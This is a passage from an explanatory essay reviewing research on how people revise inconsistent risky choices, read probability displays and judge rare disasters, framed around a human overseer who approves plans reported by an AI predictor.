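|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice if asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

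In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their gambles in a way that still broke the rule. Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, if the Overseer would pick Plan A from A, B and C, she should still pick it after Plan C drops out. Branch independence is the part of the independence axiom that the Allais choices break. Under this rule, if two options share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it with the same new outcome in both shouldn't change which option she prefers.

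People readily corrected plain inconsistencies, but they were much less willing to correct violations of independence, the main axiom at issue in the dispute about risk. A follow-up with 500 people online weakens the evidence on independence further. Participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but those who had chosen the opposite rule, which nobody defends, changed their gambles to fit that rule at the same rate. Many of the online revisions may therefore have come from people who were confused or who went along with whatever rule was on the screen.

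The participants most willing to revise also tended to score lower on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence about twice as often as they gave up the axiom (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. Many reflective participants did revise, so this doesn't show that reflective people reject independence, but it makes revision look less like the result of careful thought.

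### Violations that people keep on purpose

Herweg and colleagues suspected that this procedure had favoured the axioms. An axiom may look more attractive next to an absurd opposite than it would alone, and a rule about coloured circles gives people no reason to want an exception. They ran a modified version with 237 participants at the University of Bonn, dropping the opposites and calling the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. For each axiom, participants reviewed all their related choices together, whether or not they had broken it.

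They also picked gambles where people might have a reason to violate an axiom, such as avoiding regret. In one pair, the better gamble pays €30 with probability 0.20, €9 with probability 0.42 and nothing otherwise. The other has the same chance of €30 but only a 0.38 chance of €9, so the first dominates it. But the same draw determines both payoffs, and there is a 20% chance that the better gamble pays nothing while the worse one pays €30. Someone who wanted to avoid that regret might knowingly take the worse gamble.

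Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her gambles to fit the axiom and in the end wanted to follow it. They counted it as intentional if in the end she still broke the axiom and did not want to follow it. They treated each person's behaviour under each axiom as a separate case, and could clearly classify the violations in about a quarter of cases. Nearly 70% of these were intentional. The share was 91% for branch independence and 45% for dominance.

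More than half of the participants' behavior was too mixed to classify. Among the rest, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose. The last group was about 23% of all participants, so the experiment doesn't show that most people reject the axioms.

Much of the disagreement between Herweg and colleagues and Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which people they counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck only examined revisions by people who had first asked to follow the axiom, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, from 91% to 63% for branch independence and from 45% to 13% for dominance.

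Both ways of counting are biased. People who reject an axiom are the most likely to break it on purpose, so leaving them out makes violations look more like mistakes. But including them treats anyone who wouldn't have an axiom applied for her as someone who rejects it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a person can agree with an axiom and still want to make the choice herself, because she expects to follow it anyway. If she then broke it without noticing and clicked through the revision screens, Herweg and colleagues would count her violation as intentional.

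In 29% of the intentional cases, people had changed their minds about the axiom by the end, compared with under 3% of the mistakes. These people had asked to follow the axiom, then dropped it after seeing what it implied for their own choices. That is much better evidence of a considered view than leaving a box unticked. In the other 71% of intentional cases, people had never asked to follow the axiom.

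The way the gambles appeared on screen explains less of the disagreement. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the plain lists of prizes and probabilities that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. Between 71% and 87% of the clear violations of transitivity, consistency and branch independence were still intentional. But nobody chose a dominated gamble, whereas 52% of the original participants had done so at least once. The plain lists made dominance easy to spot and also hid the draws that might cause regret, so they could have prevented either mistaken choices or deliberate ones made to avoid regret.

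Herweg and colleagues didn't test their other changes separately. In their experiment, only 40% of participants said they wanted to follow branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Some of that gap could come from the absence of absurd opposites, the new wording, or a more exact description of the rule.

### What a refusal to revise can mean

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the Ohio data axiom by axiom. They reproduced the original calculations exactly, but those calculations had treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people, and had given more weight to axioms with more questions. After correcting these problems, they found that people revised more readily to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They found no reliable difference for independence, branch independence,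 dominance or consistency, but some of these comparisons had little power to detect one. For example, only eight conflicts involved the opposite of branch independence.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. People who had chosen the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% among people who had chosen and broken its opposite. The original finding held for this rule, but the effect was much smaller than in Ohio. The new participants may also have understood less, since 51% asked to follow the opposite rule.

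This experiment is relevant to whether adding Plan C to the list should change the Overseer's choice between A and B. It provides no new evidence about the certainty effect.

Bayle and colleagues consider two explanations for why people rarely correct their violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, which fits Slovic and Tversky's results. Or they may fail to see how it applies to their choices, because independence, branch independence and dominance all involve mixtures of gambles, which are hard to think about.

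The results for dominance suggest that the second explanation is right at least some of the time. In Ohio it was the most popular rule, and 90% of participants asked to follow it. Yet people corrected only 29% of their violations and left 49% unchanged, even after reading an explanation. It is hard to believe that so many had a considered reason to accept a worse gamble. So when the Overseer keeps a pair of choices that violates independence, that alone doesn't show that she has understood the objection. Fatigue might also contribute. Participants left 31% of conflicts unchanged the first time they could revise under a given axiom and 40% the last time, although this difference could be due to chance.

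Her agreement to revise would also be weak evidence, because so many people online revised to fit the opposite rule. An institution could guard against this by sometimes showing her a bad principle to see whether she accepts it. It could also ask her to explain the conflict in her own words before she decides what to do about it.

Even a sincere revision doesn't settle what the Overseer should have chosen. If she prefers Plan A without the coin toss and the diluted Plan B with it, she can become consistent by switching to Plan B in the original problem, which is bolder, or to the diluted Plan A in the version with the toss, which is more cautious. Savage made the cautious change. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't set out to learn whether revised choices were more cautious, and their gambles were too unusual to settle it. If an institution learned only that the Overseer wanted to be consistent, it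 still wouldn't know whether to approve Plan B.

### Three tests for a single choice

Revision experiments depend on people making conflicting choices. An Overseer who takes Plan A once hasn't broken any axiom, but she may still have chosen badly. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to detect such mistakes, in experiments with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

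Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, who knew exactly what the chooser cared about and could work out the best option without error, would have chosen differently. An improvable choice can still be sensible, because the effort a shortcut saves may matter more than the better option it misses. They take the chooser's aims as given, because they doubt that any evidence could show that a person who fully understood the consequences should have wanted something else. Their tests therefore look for people who misunderstood the options, or who understood them but failed to find the one they would like best.

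In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. One bag might pay $30 with probability 0.80, which is worth $24 on average, while the other paid a sure $23 or $25. The sure amount was a dollar above the average as often as a dollar below it, so someone who cared only about expected value would take it half the time. People took it 74% of the time, which shows the usual caution. In other questions, Bernheim and colleagues divided both probabilities by five, so that people chose between, say, a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. With nothing certain, people chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often, which is the usual certainty effect.

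Before each choice, some participants filled in a table with the probability and payment for every colour of ticket. They made errors in 11% of the tables. If misunderstanding caused the caution, people should have chosen the sure amount more often after an incorrect table, but they chose it 67% of the time after an incorrect table and 75% after a correct one. The certainty effect was also larger after correct tables, so by this test neither pattern is a mistake.

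Bernheim and colleagues used riskless questions to measure how many mistakes the test misses. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, often written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30, so one bag was certain to pay more than the other. About a quarter of the wrong choices followed a correct table. The people who made them tended to avoid the bag that required a calculation, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic. An Overseer could likewise state every probability in Plan B correctly and still choose Plan A because Plan A's value is printed as a plain 80.

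**Asking for confidence.** After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A person who doubts her decision may know that she made it badly. Participants gave ratings below 50 for 11% of the choices involving risk. In those choices, they took the safer option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% in the rest, and the certainty effect was reversed. If low confidence is a sign of a mistake, people erred by not being cautious enough.

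**Matching against riskless tasks.** Oprea's mirrors rely on the same reasoning, that a pattern is probably an error if it also appears without risk. To test the Overseer this way, an institution could replace Plan B with a plan for 100 substations, of which 99 each gain 1 and one loses 5, for a guaranteed total of 94. Choosing 80 instead would clearly be a mistake. Some participants made all their choices before they filled in any tables. When one bag's payment was a plain amount and the other's was a formula, they took the plain amount 64% of the time, although it was larger only half the time. When both payments were formulas, they chose the option that looked safer 14 percentage points less often. This resembles the certainty effect, so by this test caution is the mistake.

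Two of the tests therefore give opposite results for the same behaviour, and the third shows nothing wrong with it. The tests could be detecting different errors, but Bernheim and colleagues found serious faults in both the confidence and matching tests.

The matching test fails if people mistake the riskless questions for risky ones, as Oprea's critics suspected some of his participants had done. When participants had to fill in the tables before choosing, their error rate on riskless questions fell from 24% to 11%, while their caution about real risks hardly changed. Another experiment, with 300 people, added a red box to each riskless question as a reminder that it involved no risk. The match largely disappeared both when Bernheim and colleagues tried to prevent confusion and when they excluded the people who showed it.

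They also examined why some matching remained. Some people seem to have used their feelings about gambles as a shortcut around the arithmetic, and others avoided an option because they weren't sure they had calculated it correctly. These are errors in a riskless question, but they don't imply that the person chose badly when the risk was real. The evidence did not support explanations that would imply bad choices under real risk, such as people making the same arithmetical slips in both kinds of question.

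These findings strengthen the case of Oprea's critics, although some findings rely on what people said about their own thinking. They don't show that the caution was well judged. The table test misses errors even in simple questions, and probably misses more when people must also decide how much a risk bothers them.

### What low confidence shows

Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to explain what they mean by low confidence. Participants read an example of each of eight possible reasons and took a short test on them, which 83% passed. Each participant then rated all eight.

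Four of the reasons imply that the person thinks she could have chosen better. She may have failed to understand the options, misapplied her own standard, thought too little about what she wanted, or used an unreliable shortcut. The other four reasons don't imply this. She may see more than one reasonable way to weigh the options, be unsure how an outcome will feel, find the options almost equally good, or know that the gamble she chose might lose.

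For risky choices, people gave the top rating to a reason that implied a better choice was available only 22% of the time, and to a reason that didn't 87% of the time (the total exceeds 100% because of ties). The reason they most often rated top, for half of the choices, was that the chosen option might turn out badly. This helps explain why people who chose gambles reported less confidence. In riskless questions, 52% of the top ratings went to reasons that implied a better choice was available, so the same confidence rating meant something different in risky and riskless questions.

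The problem remained when another 349 people answered a more carefully worded question about how certain they were that their choice was best, given their preferences and the information they had. Reasons that implied a better choice came top for 38% of risky choices, and other reasons came top for 81%.

Low confidence can still help predict behaviour. Enke and Graeber's research on cognitive uncertainty, for example, linked doubt to weaker responses to the numbers. Bernheim and colleagues dispute that a low confidence rating shows the person thinks she chose badly, but they don't dispute that confidence can be linked to behaviour. In their own questions about risk, however, people with low confidence responded more strongly to changes in the numbers.

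Suppose the Overseer approves Plan B and rates her confidence at 45. She may only be acknowledging the 1% chance of a blackout that the Predictor reported. If she values Plan B at 81 and Plan A at 80, she may also feel unsure because the plans are nearly equal to her, so she would lose little by choosing the wrong one. A rating of 95 would not prove that she had read the report correctly either, because people are often confident in their misconceptions.

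The institution would learn more by asking why she was unsure. Bernheim and colleagues think it may be reasonable to disregard a choice when someone says she doubts that she understood the options or their consequences. They are less hopeful about subtler questions, such as whether she applied her own standards properly, because people may not interpret such questions as the researcher intends.

Using the rating alone to decide which approvals need a second look would also affect what the institution approves. In the main experiment, people took the riskier option in 57% of the choices they rated below 50, but in only 22% of the others. Reviewers would therefore see disproportionately many approvals of plans like B, and could easily miss an Overseer who confidently chose Plan A because she misread the 0.01.

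## Whether a better display makes a distribution readable

An Overseer who chooses Plan A because she misread the 0.01 needs a clearer report. Some psychologists think many people who seem bad at probability also need clearer information. The best known, Gerd Gigerenzer, has argued since the 1990s that people reason fairly well about chance when information comes in a familiar form.

Ralph Hertwig has applied a similar argument to how people learn about risks. Schulze and Hertwig, in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, point out an apparent contradiction between research showing that babies are surprisingly good at learning from statistical patterns and research showing that adults often fail at probability problems. The babies typically watch events, such as coloured balls coming out of a box, whereas the adults typically read a paragraph of percentages.

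If most errors come from the format, an institution could prevent them by redesigning the Predictor's report, without having to retrain or overrule the Overseer.

### Counting instead of calculating

Suppose a warning system checks plans like Plan B. It raises an alarm for 90% of the plans that would cause a blackout and for 5% of those that wouldn't. If the alarm sounds for Plan B, many people would put the chance of a blackout near 90%, but it is only about 15%:

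0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154.

Gigerenzer recommends presenting the same facts as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases sorted into groups and subgroups. Of 1,000 plans like Plan B, 10 would cause a blackout, and the alarm would sound for 9 of them. It would also sound for about 50 of the 990 safe plans, so only 9 of about 59 alarms would be genuine. These counts already reflect the proportions of dangerous and safe plans, whereas a reader given the figures of 90% and 5% has to multiply by those proportions.

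In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems of this kind. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower success rates of 4% and 24%. Natural frequencies clearly help, but about three-quarters of the answers in the meta-analysis were wrong even with them, so people also have trouble with the reasoning itself.

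Natural frequencies are most useful when the Overseer has to combine several probabilities, as she does with the alarm. They help less with the choice between Plan A and Plan B, because the Predictor has already combined the probabilities. Writing "1 in 100" instead of "0.01" may stop her from misplacing a decimal point, but she still has to decide how much a 1 in 100 chance of a blackout should count.

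### Learning from simulated outcomes

The Predictor could instead let the Overseer experience each plan. She would press a button to simulate one outcome of Plan B, and keep pressing it until she felt she knew the plan.

People who learn about risks from experience choose differently from people who read about them. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues illustrate it with vaccination in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Parents can read that a vaccine gives up to 1 child in 1,000 a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figures but has also vaccinated many children without seeing either reaction, so the doctor may worry less.

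They tested this in 2004 with 100 students in Haifa. Half read the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample outcomes from each for as long as they liked before choosing one for a real payoff. Each student faced three of six problems. The table shows the share who took the gamble in the four problems where the alternative was a sure outcome.

| Gamble and alternative | Read the probabilities | Sampled outcomes |
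|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or losing 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Only 25 students in each group saw any one problem, so the individual figures are rough. But every difference was in the direction we would expect if people who sampled gave rare outcomes too little weight. In the last row, which is the closest to Plan B, most students who read about a 10% chance of a large loss paid to avoid it, while most who sampled accepted it.

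Many of the students had never seen the loss, or had seen it too rarely. The median student drew only 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Small samples usually underrepresent rare outcomes, because most contain none and a few contain far too many.

Plan B shows how badly this can go. The chance that ten simulated outcomes include no blackout is

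0.99¹⁰ = 0.904,

so about nine Overseers in ten would see only benefits of 100 and conclude that Plan B was plainly better than Plan A. An Overseer who happened to see one blackout would get an average of (9 × 100 − 500) / 10 = 40 and conclude that it was much worse. No sample of ten can have an average close to the true 94. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one blackout, she would need 299 draws, and even then she could easily confuse Plan B with Plan C, in which a blackout is twice as likely.

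*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. However, the gap persisted when sampling error was almost absent. The review also found signs that people weighted probabilities differently after sampling when one option was risky and the other safe, as in the choice between Plan A and Plan B. So even if a designer showed the Overseer exactly 100 outcomes with exactly one blackout, she might respond less to the risk than if she had read that it was 1%.

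An overseer might give too little weight to a possible blackout when choosing, even if she could say how likely it was. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, studied people who had learned about a rare event by observing it. According to Qin (2024), in *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk*, these people overestimated the event's probability when asked but chose as if it were less likely than it was.

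Some of the gap may be reasonable. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that the two groups usually receive different information, as well as learning it in different ways. One group is told the gamble's probabilities, while the other sees a sample, which is only evidence about them. If an Overseer sees one blackout in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance is about 0.03% to 5.4%. That Overseer has less reason to be sure which plan is better than one who has read that the chance is 0.01 and has good reason to trust that figure.

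### Reading a whole distribution

So far the Overseer has needed to understand one probability. A realistic report might cover hundreds of possible outcomes, and she would need to understand the shape of the whole distribution.

People can learn a distribution better than their answers to conventional questions suggest. In 2014 Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild showed people 100 numbers, one after another, and then tested what they had learned. Some people answered questions about the distribution, such as what value a given share of the numbers fell below. Others rebuilt it on the screen by stacking 100 markers in columns. Those who rebuilt it were more accurate on nearly every measure. An institution could similarly test whether an Overseer has understood a report by asking her to draw the distribution from memory.

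Charts often fail because readers mistake what they show. Charts usually show uncertainty as an interval, such as an error bar. *MetaExplorer* (2023), which describes a tool for combining the results of studies, cites many studies showing that people misread intervals. One cause is that bars that look identical can show either the range in which most outcomes fall or the uncertainty in an estimate of the average outcome, which can be far narrower.

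In 2020 Jake Hofman, Goldstein and Jessica Hullman asked people what they would pay for better equipment in an imaginary contest. Compared with people who saw the range of individual results, those who saw error bars for the average results were willing to pay more and overestimated how much the equipment would help.

This confusion could determine whether an Overseer chooses Plan B. The standard deviation of Plan B's outcomes is about 60, so if the Predictor ran 10,000 simulations, a 95% interval for the average would run from roughly 92.8 to 95.2. An Overseer who took this for the range of outcomes would think that Plan B was always better than Plan A's 80. An interval for individual outcomes wouldn't help her either. Because 99% of the outcomes are exactly 100, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are both 100, and the chart would leave out the blackout and show no uncertainty.

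Hurricane forecast maps have similar problems. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone that should contain the centre of the storm about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because forecasts become less certain further ahead, but Ian Ruginski and colleagues found in 2016 that people often thought the storm itself would grow. The researchers also tested a display of many possible tracks, which reduced this error. But in 2017 Lace Padilla and colleagues found that this kind of display led to a different error, because people expected more damage at a location if one of the tracks happened to pass over it.

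### Dots, animations and the missing blackout

Researchers have looked for displays that let people count outcomes instead of interpreting a shape. One is the quantile dotplot, which divides a distribution into equal shares of probability and draws a dot for each. If a chart has 20 dots and 3 lie below zero, the chance of a loss is about 15%.

Matthew Kay and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 with predictions of bus arrival times. People's estimates of the probabilities varied about 1.15 times less with dotplots than with density plots, which show probability as the height of a smooth curve. The improvement was small, but a 2018 follow-up by Michael Fernandes and colleagues found that dotplots also helped people make decisions. Participants chose when to leave for the bus and earned money for choosing well. Those who saw 50 dots earned 97% of the best expected payoff, 5 percentage points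 more than those who saw a single predicted time.

Dotplots take some getting used to. In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people found them vaguer than density plots, and their comments suggested that they had never seen one. In a second pilot, which added an explanation, people rated dotplots as more concrete than density plots.

Another approach is to animate the distribution by showing one possible outcome after another. Hullman and colleagues introduced these hypothetical outcome plots in 2015 and found that people judged how often one quantity would exceed another more accurately with the plots than with error bars.

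*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared the main designs in an experiment with 622 people. Participants saw the points that an imaginary sports team might score with and without a new player, and estimated how often the team would do better with the player. Their average error was 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with intervals. The difference between animations and intervals was not reliable.

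These results concern typical outcomes and don't carry over to rare disasters. In a 20-dot plot, each dot stands for a 5% chance. If the Predictor drew Plan B this way, all 20 dots would sit at 100, because the lowest dot represents the 2.5th percentile and the blackout occupies only the lowest 1%. An Overseer who counted the dots correctly would conclude that Plan B was certain to beat Plan A.

A 100-dot plot would put one dot at −500, but it would again leave out a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A density plot or bar chart would make the blackout hard to see. If the bar for Plan B's benefit were 10 centimetres tall, the blackout's would be about a millimetre. The animation that Kale and colleagues used would leave out the blackout, because it cycled through the same 20 outcomes as the dotplot. If it showed random draws instead, at the same speed of 2.5 a second, the Overseer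 would have to watch for two minutes to have a 95% chance of seeing a blackout.

Showing the rare outcome separately, perhaps in a box that lists its size and probability, would prevent the overseer from overlooking it. But it would also give a 1% chance its own space on the screen, perhaps as much as the other 99% gets, so we can't assume she would give it the right weight.

### Reading well and choosing badly

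Kale and colleagues also asked participants whether they would pay an imaginary $1 million for the player to improve their chance of winning $3.17 million. People did not make their best decisions with the displays that gave them the best estimates. When outcomes varied little, they decided best with density plots, or with dotplots that had a line marking the average. When outcomes varied a lot, they paid too readily with every design. On average, they bought the player even when their chance of winning with the player was 9.5 percentage points too low to justify the price.

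The participants' own descriptions help explain this. Of the 442 who gave useful answers, 62% mentioned how far apart the two distributions were but not how spread out each one was. Many also changed methods during the experiment. People often used a shortcut even when they had the information needed for a good decision.

Other research supports treating judgement and decision-making as separate skills. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) tested people on dotplots, density plots and bars, using both judgement questions and equivalent decisions. The first experiment found no clear difference in accuracy between the two tasks, and in the second people did slightly better on the decisions. So decisions aren't always worse than estimates, but testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites Hullman's similar warning that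 people who read a chart of probabilities accurately still may not choose well.

The remaining error may come from how people act on probabilities they have read correctly, as experiments on weather warnings suggest. In one experiment that Qin reviews, people could spend 90 points on protection from a tornado or risk losing 1,000. Protection was worth buying, on average, if the chance of a tornado was above 9%. In several such experiments, people read the stated probabilities almost correctly, and if anything estimated them slightly too high, yet they went unprotected too often.

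Qin's own experiments estimated the probability at which people began to protect themselves. This threshold tended to lie between the break-even point and 50%, and changing the costs or the framing moved it without affecting how likely people thought the event was. If the Overseer's threshold were also above the break-even point, she could read every report correctly and still approve bad plans. Plan B breaks even with Plan A at about a 3% chance of a blackout, when she takes the outcomes at face value. If she rejected only plans with a risk above 10%, she would approve a version of Plan B with a 6% risk, which is worth 64, less than Plan A.

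This is the opposite of the caution that prospect theory predicts for small chances of a loss. The difference may depend on the task. In most of the weather experiments, people could only lose points. In one where they could also gain points, they were too cautious. Either way, showing the probability more clearly wouldn't correct a badly placed threshold.

Showing uncertainty can still be better than hiding it. In the first experiment of *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain an AI system was about its predictions. The Overseer has more reason to want this information than a bus passenger does, because if she saw only Plan B's most likely outcome, 100, she would not know about the blackout.

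### Words and single numbers

Many reports on risk use a phrase such as "very unlikely" instead of giving a distribution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of these phrases in IPCC reports interpreted both as much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase in the sentence. A larger study in 24 countries, published in 2014, found the same benefit.

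Even a reader who remembered the definition of "very unlikely" couldn't use it to choose between the plans. It covers any chance from 0 to 10%, a range that includes the break-even point of 1 in 30. Plan B is worth 99.4 if the chance of a blackout is 1 in 1,000, but 70 if it is 1 in 20.

AI developers also describe risk in words. In a 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own, Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible. One reader might take this to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. The levels "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's safety framework describe what a model could do, but a reader could easily mistake them for estimates of how likely harm is. A developer may have no defensible number to replace such words, but it could still give a range or say which probabilities would have changed its decision.

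A probability stated as a number can still be ambiguous. In a 1999 experiment that Qin describes, people who heard that a traveller had a 20% chance of catching malaria felt that infection was less likely if the destination was Hawaii than if it was India. An Overseer who has run a reliable grid for years might similarly discount a 1% chance of a blackout. She could be making a mistake, or using relevant knowledge that the Predictor lacks.

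She also has to interpret the Predictor's accuracy. If she is unsure what it implies, the adjustment towards the middle described earlier would lead her to treat 95% accuracy as somewhat lower and 55% as somewhat higher. She would then trust a good Predictor too little and a poor one too much.

Explaining a system's accuracy may not be enough to make people use it well. In a study by He and Buijsman, people predicted the outcome of loans with help from an AI system, and familiar analogies explained the system's stated accuracy. Analogies can make accuracy easier to understand, but participants still failed to rely on the system when they should have. The researchers suspected that they overestimated their own skill at the task. An Overseer with the same problem would need evidence about how often she is right, and explaining the Predictor's record doesn't provide that.

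More troublingly, inaccurate probabilities might help people make better decisions. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people tended to ignore an AI system's advice when its stated confidence was middling. They decided better when the advice matched their own skewed sense of confidence than when the system reported accurate probabilities.

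If a designer applied this idea to Plan B and assumed that the Overseer weighted probabilities as in cumulative prospect theory, the Predictor would have to report a 0.01 chance of a loss as about 0.0013 for her to treat it as 0.01. An Overseer who took that number at face value would underestimate the probability almost eightfold. Nobody could use the report to check the Predictor's record, and the Overseer would be approving a plan that the institution had deliberately misdescribed.

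### How far the display steers the decision

A designer can influence the Overseer without misreporting anything. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) gave participants a task much like hers. They played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. They saw a wind speed forecast and decided whether to switch off the power, which cost a little money, or leave it on and risk a larger penalty if the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour.

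In earlier experiments with this task, people switched off the power more often when the chart showed a 95% interval than when it showed a 50% interval. Suppose the forecast wind speed is 40 miles per hour, with a standard deviation of 8. The 50% interval, about 35 to 45, stays below the danger line, while the 95% interval, about 24 to 56, crosses it. The chance of dangerous wind is about 11% in both cases, but people seem to respond to whether the shaded band touches the line.

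This shortcut isn't necessarily bad. In the 2026 experiments, anyone who switched off whenever the band crossed the line would have made the best choice every time. The payoffs made switching off worthwhile when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. A 50% interval crosses the line when that chance exceeds 25%, and the experiments used forecasts with chances of 25% and 50% but nothing in between.

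But the designer then chooses the threshold. To compare Plan B with Plan A, she could draw a band that leaves out the worst 1 in 30 outcomes, so that it would reach the blackout only if Plan B had the lower expected value. This would suit an Overseer who takes the outcomes at face value, but it would mislead one who gives the blackout a utility of −3,000. For that Overseer, the plans break even when the chance of a blackout is about 1 in 155. The actual chance is 1 in 100, so the Overseer should reject Plan B, but the band would leave out the blackout and make the plan look safe.

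A short label can change decisions too. In their first experiment, Fygenson and colleagues showed 296 people forecasts with a note that the forecasters' confidence was low, a note that it was high, or no note. The high-confidence note made little difference. The low-confidence note made people more likely to switch off the power when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely when it was 50% or 75%.

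When the forecast came with a note saying confidence was low, people's choices moved closer to fifty-fifty, as if the note had made them less sure what the forecast implied. If they had treated low confidence as a reason for caution, as in the Ellsberg problem, they would have switched off more often at every level of risk. A second experiment, with 314 people, found much the same pattern when symbols accompanied the confidence labels. So a warning that the Predictor is unreliable could make an Overseer more willing to approve a dangerous plan.

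Counts, which make the alarm problem easier, can also change how dangerous something seems. In 2000 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of the clinicians told that the patient had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so. The count may have led clinicians to picture the violent patients, but the difference doesn't show that they misunderstood the percentage.

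Charts can have similar effects. Eric Stone and colleagues found in 2003 that people were more eager to avoid a risk when a chart showed only the people harmed than when they read the figures. The effect disappeared when the chart also showed everyone unharmed. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments, set in medicine, on warnings about an AI system's mistakes (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*). In one, they described the same error rate as either the system's accuracy or its risk of error, and emphasising the risk of error protected people better from the system's mistakes.

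These effects are harder to correct than a misread interval, because the reader may have understood the probability in both formats. If the Overseer rejects Plan B after reading "1 in 100" and approves it after reading "1%", nobody can tell from the numbers alone which response reflects her values. An institution could at least fix the format before anyone sees the forecasts, so that the designer can't choose one to suit a particular plan. For important decisions, it could also show her the forecasts in two formats, some time apart, and ask her to explain any reversal before the plan goes ahead.

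## Whether judgement holds up for rare disasters and repeated approvals

Most experiments on risky choice use small sums and moderate probabilities. An overseer may have to judge tiny chances of great harm, week after week. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) reviewed research on decisions that could lead to large losses and are hard to reverse. They found that people still rely on simple rules of thumb when a catastrophe is possible.

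People often don't consider probabilities at all when they judge risks. In one experiment in the review, only 22% of people judging risky business decisions asked how likely the outcomes were. Another group received exact probabilities, but fewer than 20% of them mentioned probability when they explained their thinking. So even if the Predictor reports a risk correctly, the Overseer might ignore the probability when choosing.

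### Telling small risks apart

Plan B's 1% chance of a blackout is large compared with many risks that institutions worry about. Suppose two other plans each yield 100 unless they cause a disaster that costs 500,000. The chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000,000 for the first plan and 1 in 10,000 for the second. At face value, the first plan is worth about 99.5 and the second about 50, so the first is better than Plan A, which is worth 80, and the second is worse. An Overseer who treats both chances as "tiny" will get one of these two decisions wrong.

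People find it hard to judge differences between low probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether members of the public could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when given the likelihood of a serious accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, including comparisons with risks at other points on the probability scale that they already have feelings about. An institution could accurately tell the Overseer that 1 in 1,000,000 is about the chance of tossing 20 heads in a row, but this probably wouldn't help much, because few people associate coin tosses with danger.

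Insurance experiments suggest how badly people can judge rare risks without such help. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* that many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, increasing it a thousandfold had almost no effect on what people would pay. The amount depended far more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was. The thousandfold result is less relevant to an Overseer who has an exact figure and trusts it, but one who doubts the Predictor may be in much the same position as these participants.

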